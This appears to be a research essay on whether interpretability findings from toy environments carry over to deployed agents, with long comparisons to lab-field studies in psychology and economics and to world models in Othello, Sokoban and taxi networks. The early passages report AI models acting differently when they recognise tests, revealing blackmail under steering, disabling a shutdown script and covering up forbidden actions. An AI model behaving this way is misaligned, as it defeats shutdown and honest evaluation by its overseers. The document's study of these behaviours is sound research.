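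Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, in which the measured rate fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The team had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda and his co-authors note that the direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the behaviour instead of uncovering it, but they doubt that this explains the result.

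The Google DeepMind team is wary of toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models specially trained to show some behaviour. They worry that people who explore such models may end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". They still think such projects can be excellent, but ask for a more convincing goal and proxy task. Their examples are all small or altered networks. A full-size model in a text maze is a different case, because only the task is artificial.

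One of the team's own case studies used a rather artificial task. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which it could access in the terminal. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. This remedy did not fully carry over to other models, as the research group Palisade later found that some Codex coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

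When a model is very different from the systems researchers ultimately care about, the team expects most discoveries about it to have little direct use, and values them mainly as evidence about which methods work. For example, the team used SAEs to discover that language models represent whether they recognise a named person or thing, but now considers this more important as a demonstration of SAEs than for what it revealed about false answers. By the same reasoning, the most useful lesson from the maze experiments might be that single-layer patching can miss a great deal, whether or not the finding about the model's map carries over to other tasks.

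Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim used to be to fully understand how networks work, but over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

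Another reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens Google DeepMind's advice to start with simple methods such as reading the model's reasoning. Reading it worked well in the shutdown study, but will reveal less about models that write less of their reasoning down.

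Both teams still see value in basic research. Anthropic's team studies how models think and generalise, and Google DeepMind's team regards complete reverse-engineering as one reasonable bet among several. The camps also overlap, since Nanda, Lindsey and Mor Geva (a co-author of the paper on agents) all helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### Whether task scores displace understanding

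Critics of the pragmatic approach fear that researchers who aim for a score will stop trying to understand the model. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, describes two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for improving a chosen metric. Methods that look inside a model take extra work and must still compete with simpler methods that don't. If the metric is all that counts, only projects that improve it will survive, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. Yogesh gives the NLA as an example, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which statement in its description.

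In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the goal of full understanding, speaking personally and not for OpenAI's interpretability team. Gao compares fixes that nobody understands to changing a program's settings at random until it works, when it may break again at any time and nobody will know why. Gao also wants knowledge that will outlast current models, because future AI will probably be very different. Such understanding matters for transfer because someone who knows why a detector works in a game has a better idea of which changes would break it.

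Gao also thinks that studying small models will help researchers understand large ones, and that fully understanding GPT-1 would teach them a lot about how to understand GPT-2. Gao's team can now explain some simple behaviours with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. An earlier explanation of a roughly similar behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. However, the comparison is less direct because Gao's team trained new models to be interpretable. Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. A commenter on the post doubts that full understanding is possible, because no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and some overlooked structure could always invalidate an explanation.

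The main reply from Google DeepMind's team is that researchers easily fool themselves and need a way to catch their mistakes. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, for example, and judged progress largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations. Those scores improved, but nobody knew how good they had to be. The team learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. It had expected detectors built on SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not.

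A proxy task can also test understanding. A researcher who thinks they know why a model deceives someone can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop it, and then try that change. This partly answers Yogesh's objection, because a wrong explanation will often lead to a wrong prediction.

The team agrees that proxy tasks can mislead. It cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it. A lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed on the proxy without achieving the goal, and to test on different data.

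Lindsey is more cautious about proxy tasks, and told the Google DeepMind team that such tasks are useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, several steering directions stopped the model from ever mentioning that it was in a test, but did not bring out the blackmail that other directions revealed. A researcher who counted only the mentions would have thought all of these directions worked.

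A deeper disagreement is about how discoveries happen. A commenter called Richard argues that people can almost never say in advance how an important breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have. Google DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) suggests a compromise in which an AI assistant is trained to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, using only a short list of concepts that people can inspect. The first such assistant learned from ordinary web text, so one for agents would probably need training on agent runs as well.

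The dispute matters less for toy environments than it first appears. A proxy task set in one game has the same weakness as a finding from that game, because a high score may depend on the game's quirks. So proxy tasks keep researchers from fooling themselves only about the situations those tasks cover.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that experiments could settle, such as whether the same mechanisms recur across models. The hope that a maze result from GPT-OSS-20B applies to another company's coding agent depends heavily on whether they do. To find out, researchers would have to look for the same mechanism in models with different training and check whether it does the same job in each. People who study the deployed model directly need the answer less.

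It is also unclear whether detectors stay accurate on new inputs, even when the model's weights stay the same. To find out, researchers have to count a detector's errors in a new setting without refitting it.

Whether long trajectories need a different kind of explanation depends on how agents fail. If researchers can trace most failures to a single decision, they may be able to adapt existing tools. Aghzal and colleagues are right that the field needs new tools if failures usually build up from many small errors or arise from an interaction with the environment.

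For people who run agents, the most important question is whether internal readings help with real failures. These readings should be compared with easier methods, such as reading the agent's written reasoning, checking its commands or running its code. They are worth the extra effort if they regularly reveal causes that the easier methods miss, even without a full account of the model. Otherwise, a mechanism that transfers perfectly from a maze to a repository may still be of little use to anyone running the agent.

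## How well laboratory findings hold in the field in other sciences

Interpretability researchers have very few direct comparisons between toy environments and deployments. Psychologists and economists have compared laboratory and field results for decades, because they also study behaviour in small artificial settings and hope to learn about ordinary life. Their success rates can't be applied directly to neural networks, but interpretability researchers can learn from their methods and mistakes.

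### Two large comparisons in psychology

In 1999, Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman asked whether laboratory research in psychology produces truths or trivialities. They used 21 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, that reported laboratory and field results separately. From these they took 38 pairs of laboratory and field effects. The effects in each pair had the same general cause and outcome, but the details could be very different. For example, aggression in a laboratory might mean giving a stranger a blast of noise, whereas a real assault usually starts with a quarrel between people who know each other.

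They measured each effect as the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation. Anonymity, for example, increased aggression by 0.57 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.44 in the field. Across all 38 pairs, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73, and they concluded that laboratory findings held up well in the field.

In six of the 38 pairs in their table, the laboratory and field effects have opposite signs. For example, the effect of ingratiation on how people were evaluated was 0.38 in the laboratory and −0.07 in the field. The sex difference in helping others also reversed between the laboratory and the field.

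Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the comparison with 217 pairs of laboratory and field effects from 82 meta-analyses. He measured each effect as a correlation, from −1 to 1. Laboratory and field effects correlated at 0.64 across all pairs, and at 0.71 after he removed one extreme pair, almost the same as in the earlier study. The effect changed sign between laboratory and field in 30 of the 215 pairs where neither effect was zero.

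The results varied a great deal by field of psychology and by the size of the laboratory effect:

| Laboratory effects | Correlation with field effects | Share that changed sign |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial–organisational psychology (the study of work) | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small (up to 0.20) | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium (0.20 to 0.40) | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large (above 0.40) | 0.83 | 3% |

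Without the studies of work, the overall correlation between laboratory and field results fell to 0.55. The correlation also varied by topic within a field. For studies of gender differences, for instance, it was only 0.28.

Social psychologists studied more small effects, and The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society publication, pointed out that a small effect can change direction more easily than a large one. But effect size does not explain the whole gap, because even among small effects the correlation was 0.30 in social psychology and 0.53 in the psychology of work.

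Mitchell suggested another reason in an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. He said psychologists who study work often try to recreate field conditions in the laboratory, for example by using realistic tasks, while social psychologists more often try to produce the right thoughts or feelings with materials that differ from those in the field. He did not test this explanation, and the two groups also study different topics.

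If neural networks follow a similar pattern, researchers should be most doubtful about small effects, such as Kaur and colleagues' 1.1% gain from steering, which could disappear or reverse in another environment.

### Why a high correlation does not vouch for one effect

A correlation between laboratory and field effects shows whether effects that are larger in the laboratory also tend to be larger in the field, but not whether they keep the same size or even the same sign. Suppose four effects are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the laboratory, and each is 0.3 lower in the field, at −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the smallest effect has changed sign and the next has lost three quarters of its size.

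In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects were about the same size on average, differing by only 0.01. But the individual gaps between laboratory and field had a standard deviation of 0.18, about as large as the average effect of 0.17. Someone deciding whether to adopt a particular workplace programme would therefore learn little from the overall correlation.

The choice of studies probably also makes the correlation look stronger. A topic gets a meta-analysis only after many researchers have studied it, and they tend to give up on topics that produce no results. Anderson and his colleagues acknowledged this, and added that averaging many studies removes the quirks of each one. A new finding from a single laboratory has not been filtered or averaged in this way. Neither have most findings about toy agents, which come from one team and a handful of models.

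Stereotype threat is the idea that people do worse on a test when something reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group. *Unjustified Generalization* cites a 2019 review by Shewach, Sackett and Quint, which found smaller effects in studies that more closely resembled real high-stakes tests. The laboratory studies may correctly show that the effect exists under the conditions researchers chose, but showing that it explains differences in real exam results requires separate evidence that the experiments capture what matters in a real exam.

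Mitchell concluded that researchers have to judge whether results carry over "finding by finding, setting by setting". For agents, if one probe transfers successfully, that is only weak evidence that another will, particularly if the second probe detects a different property.

### The dispute in economics

Economists have argued mostly about games that measure generosity, trust and fairness. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Many players give something, and economists have often taken this as evidence that concern for others shapes behaviour outside the laboratory too.

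Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, questioned this step. They described a person's satisfaction with an action as the sum of a moral part and a financial part:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

Here a is the action, v is the stakes, n is the strength of the social norm against the action, and s is how closely others are watching. W depends only on the money involved, whereas M also depends on n and s. If the laboratory increases s, people will behave more generously there than in private, even though their preferences are the same.

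Some of the evidence comes from experiments that directly varied how closely players were watched. In one set of dictator games, 46% of players gave at least $3 out of $10 under normal conditions. When the experimenters could not tell who had given what, only 16% did. Levitt and List note that data from two other teams cast doubt on this result.

List also studied professional sports card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although they didn't have to. He then sent buyers to a card show, where dealers did not know they were in an experiment. When buyers could not easily check a card's quality and were unlikely to return, offering more made little difference to the quality they got. Dealers at the show supplied high-quality cards only when their reputation was at risk. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between students and dealers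 would be, because dealers did nearly the same task in both settings.

The evidence on stakes was weaker. In one study, raising the amount in a dictator game from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40% to 20% of the money, but another study found no noticeable difference between $10 and $40.

Selection could also matter, because people choose whether to take part. Some card dealers refused to join the laboratory experiment but unknowingly took part at the show. They appeared less generous there than the dealers who had agreed, but they were too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

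Laboratory games are also shorter than real jobs, and most last about an hour. In a real job, workers who received an unexpected pay rise worked harder for the first few hours, but the effect then disappeared. A one-hour experiment would have missed the decline. A short game could similarly miss changes in an agent that appear only after dozens of steps. People in laboratory experiments also know they are being watched, and an agent may likewise recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

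Levitt and List accepted that laboratories may sometimes understate generosity, since people may be more generous in front of their children than in an experiment. They also accepted that results from one real market may not hold in another. They proposed using a theory of what changes between settings to predict how behaviour will change.

The economist Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List in 2011. According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), he argued that generalising is not a primary concern of laboratory experiments. On this view, every study, wherever it takes place, contributes evidence about how economic factors influence behaviour in general. He also argued that most of the features that worried them are not unique to laboratories, and that laboratory and field results often agree quite well.

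Kessler and Vesterlund, in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, offer a way to narrow the dispute by distinguishing qualitative results, such as whether higher pay increases effort, from quantitative ones, such as by how much. They argue that for most laboratory studies, only the qualitative result needs to hold elsewhere. This is a reasonable standard for testing an explanation, although Mitchell's sign changes show that results in psychology sometimes fail to meet it. It is too weak for anyone running a detector, who needs to know how many problems the detector will miss and not just that it does better than chance.

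The two sides partly disagree about what experiments are for, so more data would not fully settle the dispute. On the factual question of whether laboratory results generalize, Al-Ubaydli and List argued in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that economists needed more experiments linking the laboratory to the settings they care about before drawing strong conclusions.

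### The same people in the laboratory and outside it

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested whether people who are generous in games are also generous elsewhere. They recruited 363 people in London for three sessions in one week. Participants first answered questions about their past behaviour, such as how often they had given money to charity. On the second day they played seven games, including dictator, trust and public-good games. On the third day they did an unrelated task and were paid in notes and coins, so they would have change on them.

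As the participants left, a research assistant asked each of them for one of five kinds of help. Of those asked to carry boxes, 88% agreed, as did 70% of those asked to lend their phone. The share who gave something when asked to donate was 58% for a children's charity, 33% for an environmental charity and 50% for the laboratory itself.

The researchers compared eight decisions from the games with six measures of field behaviour (the five situations and a combined measure of donations). Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two if the games and the field behaviour were unrelated. Decisions in the games tended to correlate with one another, so the games were probably measuring something fairly stable, but it didn't predict who would help in the field.

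The results are good evidence against a strong link, but the study could easily have missed a weak one. Between 44 and 73 people faced each situation, and with 50 people a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. For some game decisions, only half of those people had played the relevant role.

The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), reached the same overall conclusion. Its review of earlier research found that 39.7% of the correlations between laboratory and field behaviour were significant, with an average of 0.14.

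Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, then tried to make the dictator game more predictive. Their field situation was a request for a charitable donation on a university square. In separate experiments, they made the game more like this situation one step at a time, and compared each participant's choice in the game with their later donation:

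| Version of the game | Correlation with donations on the square |
|---|---|
| Give to another student | 0.21 |
| Give to a charity | Slightly lower |
| Give earned money to a charity | About 0.58 |
| Give earned money to a charity collector in person | 0.65 |

Making the recipient a charity did not help by itself. The big improvement came when participants had to earn the money. But the researchers did not test the changes in other orders, so they could not tell how much each one contributed.

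The final version of the game was almost the same as the field situation, since in both a woman with a bucket asked students for money for a charity. The high correlation may partly show that people respond similarly when they get the same request twice. None of the changes to the game improved predictions of a different behaviour, whether participants later looked at information about volunteering.

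Researchers who design toy environments face the same choice. Adding files, tests and error messages to a text game might make its findings more relevant to coding agents but not to agents that book travel. Researchers should therefore decide which deployment they want to learn about before they decide what to make realistic.

### Experiments that are meant to be artificial

Douglas Mook argued in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that critics often apply the wrong test to laboratory studies. Many experiments test a theory's predictions for particular conditions, which can be as artificial as the theory allows.

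One of his examples was Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. A popular theory held that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers provide food. Harlow gave the monkeys a wire model that supplied milk and a cloth model that did not, and the monkeys clung to the cloth one. The theory predicted that they would prefer the wire one, so the result counted against it even though no monkey meets such models in the wild.

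Mook described four good uses for artificial settings. Researchers can use them to find out whether something can happen at all, or to test a prediction about the laboratory itself. They can also show that an effect is powerful, because it appears even under unnatural conditions that ought to prevent it, or study the effects of conditions that don't exist anywhere else. Levitt and List made a similar exception for experiments that test a general theory.

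This argument defends claims about decoding and causal use if researchers state them as claims about what a model can do. A well-controlled probe that decodes an opponent's strategy in a card game is evidence against the belief that language models cannot work out such a strategy, even though few people deploy agents to play cards. A successful patch in a maze can show that a model is able to use a piece of information when it acts.

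The argument does not apply to claims that a detector works on new cases, that internal readings predict real failures, or that a model usually relies on a mechanism found in a game. These claims are about how often something happens in another setting, so the evidence must include that setting. Mook himself accepted that research findings are ultimately interesting because they help us understand everyday life.

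### Reweighting a result for a new setting

Sometimes researchers can calculate what a laboratory result implies for the field. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is possible in *External Validity* (2014) and related papers. Their simplest rule is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

P refers to the laboratory and P\* to the field. The outcome is y, and do(x) means that someone sets x deliberately rather than observing it. The variable z is something that differs between the two settings, such as the participants' age. The rule weights the effect measured in the laboratory at each value of z by how common that value is in the field.

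Here is an invented example. A team has a detector that catches 95% of problems in short agent runs and 50% in long ones. Of the problem runs in its toy environment, 90% are short. In the field, only 20% are:

| Setting | Short runs | Long runs | Problems caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy environment | 0.90 × 95% = 85.5% | 0.10 × 50% = 5% | 90.5% |
| Field | 0.20 × 95% = 19% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% | 59% |

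For runs of a given length, the detector does equally well in both settings. Its overall score falls by more than 30 percentage points in the field only because long runs are more common there. Reporting only the 90.5% would mislead users, who could calculate the 59% themselves if they had the separate rate for each length.

The calculation is valid only if the effect at each value of z is the same in both settings. Long runs in a maze and long runs in a code repository may differ in much more than length. If the detector caught 30% of problems in long field runs, the overall figure would be 43%. The team could not learn this from the toy data.

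The rule also doesn't cover situations that the laboratory never sampled. Suppose the toy environment contained only short runs. The team would know that the detector catches 95% of problems in the fifth of field cases that are short runs, which contributes 19 percentage points to the overall rate. It would have no information about the other four fifths, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. Any narrower estimate would require an assumption about long runs.

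In practice, several features differ at once. Five features with four possible values each give 1,024 combinations, and a toy environment will cover very few of them. Researchers can pool some combinations, but only if they have reason to think the detector works equally well across them.

In this form, the rule also assumes that the intervention does not change z, but a detector that interrupts the agent shortens the run. The team would do better to group runs by something it knows at the start, such as the size of the repository.

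The differences between laboratory and field that Levitt and List describe suggest what to measure. Economists who want to predict how generous people are in private can vary scrutiny in the laboratory and estimate its effect. Interpretability researchers can likewise vary the length of a task, the amount of irrelevant text or the number of available actions. They can then report the results for each separately, since a single average over a convenient set of games would hide these effects.

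### Comparing mechanisms where they probably differ

The rule depends on knowing that an effect is the same in both settings, which is often what is in doubt. The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed this problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Scientists need to know how similar an animal is to humans to judge whether it is a good model for them. But if they had to study humans in full to find out, they would no longer need the animal.

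Steel proposes comparing the mechanisms in animals and humans only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Scientists first work out the steps of a process in the animal, then use what they already know about the two species to identify the steps most likely to differ, and check those in humans. If a difference at an earlier step would have to show up at a later one, checking only the later step may be enough.

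He illustrates this with aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on crops such as peanuts. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. In both species, the liver turns aflatoxin into a chemical that damages DNA, but mice are much better at neutralising it. Human livers resemble rat livers in this respect, so rats are the better guide for humans. Scientists could reach this conclusion without comparing every process in the three species.

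A similar approach could work for agents. Suppose a researcher finds that a model in a household game records where the mug is, carries that information forward, and uses it to choose a move. If the same model later works on code, it may have to carry information across thousands of tokens and distinguish between several files with similar names. The researcher could test whether the mechanism for carrying information still works there before studying the other two steps for months.

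This would take much less work than repeating the whole analysis on a real task, but it works only if researchers know what the stages are and where differences are likely. Otherwise, they could miss a difference at a stage they didn't think to check. Biologists have compared livers across many species, whereas interpretability researchers have few such comparisons. In the maze study by Arghal and colleagues, patching one layer at a time did not even reveal where the model used its map.

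### Where neural networks fit the comparison

Neural networks are in some ways far easier to study than people. A psychologist can't make someone forget an experiment and repeat it, so Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had to spread their tasks over three days to keep one from affecting the next. A model carries nothing over from earlier runs, and with fixed settings it gives the same or nearly the same results every time.

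Researchers who have a model's weights have full access to its activations, so they can record and intervene on the same layers when the model is navigating a maze and when it is working in a code repository. Economists, by contrast, had to infer from behaviour whether dealers cared about buyers or about being watched. Comparisons within the same model are therefore easy by the standards of social science, and there should be more of them. The main obstacle is that outsiders often lack access to the most capable models and to records of how customers use them.

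Many psychology experiments used students because they were easy to recruit, and interpretability researchers use small open-weight models for much the same reason. Because these subjects are chosen for convenience, a result that replicates perfectly in GPT-OSS-20B may still not hold in larger models with different training.

The comparison is weakest in how it defines the field. Mitchell could pair laboratory effects with existing field studies, but economists still have trouble deciding what their games should predict. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading journals and found that 34 mentioned real settings to which the games might apply. These settings fell into 22 categories, from charity to military actions, and the most common category appeared in only 32% of the 34 papers. With so many possible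 targets, researchers can explain away a failure by saying that the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, or find a plausible link after a positive result.

Agents have no fixed population of tasks either. The same model may fix software for one company and answer customers' emails for another, and benchmarks cover only the tasks someone chose to include. The mix also changes over time, because people give agents longer and harder jobs as the agents improve. P\*(z) in the transport rule is therefore uncertain and keeps changing. A company can estimate P\*(z) from its own recent records, but it will need to repeat the calculation when its customers start using the agent for something new.

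## Whether mechanisms found in small game-playing networks recur in large language models

Some of the most complete accounts of how a neural network works come from small networks trained on a single game. Unlike these networks, the language model agents in text mazes learned from huge amounts of ordinary text before they played a game. Results from the small networks matter for deployed agents only if large language models develop similar mechanisms.

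### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small network built like a language model, on lists of moves from 20 million random games, without showing it the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

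The team then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. Probes with a hidden layer mislabeled 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes mislabeled more than 20% of squares.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited its activations until the probe's output for one disc changed to the other colour. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network's predictions did not depend only on memorised positions.

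A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the board was simpler to read if discs were labelled "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, instead of black or white. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the old ones. The new labels suit Othello-GPT because it predicts moves for both players. The researchers could also flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a direction to the activations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe worked even on a one-layer version of the network.

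A linear probe may fail because the researchers chose the wrong labels. This could partly explain why linear probes decode the maze map in GPT-OSS-20B so poorly. Labels relative to the agent's own position would be worth trying.

Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers at once to change Othello-GPT's predictions. They suggest that later layers may still receive the old information from layers before the edit, or may undo the edit. Either could explain why patching a single layer had no effect in the maze experiments.

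According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work established that the 25-million-parameter network updates an internal representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. It may be using a shortcut that works by then because few squares are empty and more of them are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the network's late-game predictions, so it may use more than one mechanism to find legal moves.

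*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the earlier Othello work with seven families of models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found more direct evidence that they represent the board. But these models had learned from Othello moves, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text and code represents the files it is editing in a similar way.

### Plans in Sokoban networks

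Othello-GPT predicts legal moves, whether or not they help win the game. Networks that play Sokoban pursue a goal, so they are a closer comparison for agents. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a type of network called a DRC, which learns Sokoban by trial and error and has no built-in model of the game. Its activations form a grid that matches the board. For each square, the team trained linear probes to predict from which direction the player would next enter it and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more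 accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

The team then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the activations to try to make the network take the long route. At the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of cases for the player's route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random directions. The plans that the probes decode therefore seem to influence the network's moves, at least in levels designed for the test.

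The evidence was weaker on ordinary hard levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found that their edits to box directions changed its actions as intended 49.3% of the time. Edits to the player's directions worked only 7.1% of the time, although the probe predicted those directions fairly well. Allowing for edits that failed because they would have trapped a box raised the figures to 82.5% and 20.7%. The two teams measured success differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But the gap between the two probes in the second study shows that a probe can decode information well and still reveal little about whether the network causally uses it.

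A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found a likely reason for the gap. Each layer of the network has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. Many channels store the plan directly. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The earlier probes had also drawn on channels that were only correlated with the plan. Editing the player's channels directly succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits using the probe.

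The team also erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 channels that store plans cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels cut the share by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels.

Because the plan was so easy to read, the researchers could work out from the weights how the network builds it:

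1. The network marks the first few squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends these routes one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The team found the same kinds of channels and much the same weight patterns in four more networks that started from different random weights.

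The researchers tested whether the mechanism still worked on levels larger than those used in training, which were 10 × 10 including the outer walls. The network solved a zigzag level enlarged to 15 × 15 but failed on anything bigger because the plan faded as the route grew longer. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 × 25. It still failed on much larger levels, and multiplying the weights by more could leave it stuck on a wrong route.

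This is an unusually good result for interpretability because the researchers used their account of the mechanism to explain and partly fix a failure outside the training conditions. It also shows that a mechanism can be present in a new setting but too weak to work. A researcher who only checked that the plan channels existed on the larger board would have expected the network to succeed.

Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other kinds of network, or other games, may lead to quite different algorithms. They also can't explain how the network decides to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

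In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) looked for planning in agents that searched a 96 × 96 grid for food and water, avoided predators, and restarted in a new world whenever they died. A decoder could use an agent's activations to predict its position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. The researchers interpret this as a strong sign of planning, but they do not describe editing the activations to see whether the agent changed course. An agent that regularly walks between the same patches of food would also be fairly predictable without a plan. The researchers had also trained their agents to track their own positions, which may have made their movements easier to decode.

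### Taxi routes and orbits

A network can make good predictions without having an accurate picture of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The best network, trained on random walks, chose legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map the team reconstructed from its routes contained physically impossible streets. The network also did much worse when the researchers forced it to take frequent detours. They concluded that it was very far from recovering the true map.

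In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network and found an accurate map after all. They could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. In 200 test cases, they changed the network's encoded position to a different intersection near the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

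The network's mistakes came mainly from errors in its internal representation of the taxi's position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their representations overlap. On unfamiliar trips, the signal for the taxi's true position weakened, and the network sometimes acted as if the taxi were at another intersection. The test trips typically started 32 moves from the destination, whereas training trips started about 9 moves away. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

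The two studies are compatible if read as answers to different questions. The first showed that the network's behaviour was unreliable, and the second showed that a missing map was not the cause. Researchers studying agents therefore cannot conclude that a model will behave well because it contains a correct representation, even when the model uses that representation.

Whether the map formed depended on the training data. In a network of the same size trained on routes close to the shortest path, only 17.1% of intersections could be decoded with 90% accuracy. That network completed 0.2% of the detour tests, compared with 63.1% for the random-walk network. Random walks visit many more situations than efficient routes do. By analogy, a coding agent trained mainly on efficient, successful runs might learn little about the situations it reaches only after a mistake. Two models with the same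 architecture could therefore have quite different mechanisms if their training data differed.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines what a network has learned that it can apply to a new task. The researchers adapted a trained network to many small artificial datasets, all consistent with the same rules, and studied how it filled in the missing cases. For example, a network that had learned Newton's laws from planetary orbits should use those laws to fill them in. Their networks predicted orbits well, but when adapted to new physics tasks, they did not apply Newtonian mechanics and behaved as if they had learned shortcuts for each task.

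This makes it less likely that a model will reuse one mechanism everywhere. But the test measures only what a network does after it is adapted. The taxi case shows that a network can contain accurate information and fail to use it properly, so researchers would need to look inside the orbit networks to tell whether they lack the information or misuse it.

### What it means for two circuits to be the same

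Trott's five ways in which two models can share a mechanism are easier to tell apart with an example. This one uses attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from earlier tokens to later ones:

| Sense | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the components do | Both models have heads that look up the previous token |
| Position | Where the components are | The heads are about halfway through the layers |
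| Development | When they appear in training | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relations | How they connect to other components | The heads pass information to an induction head |
| Configuration | The region of weight space they occupy | The heads' weights form a similar geometric pattern |

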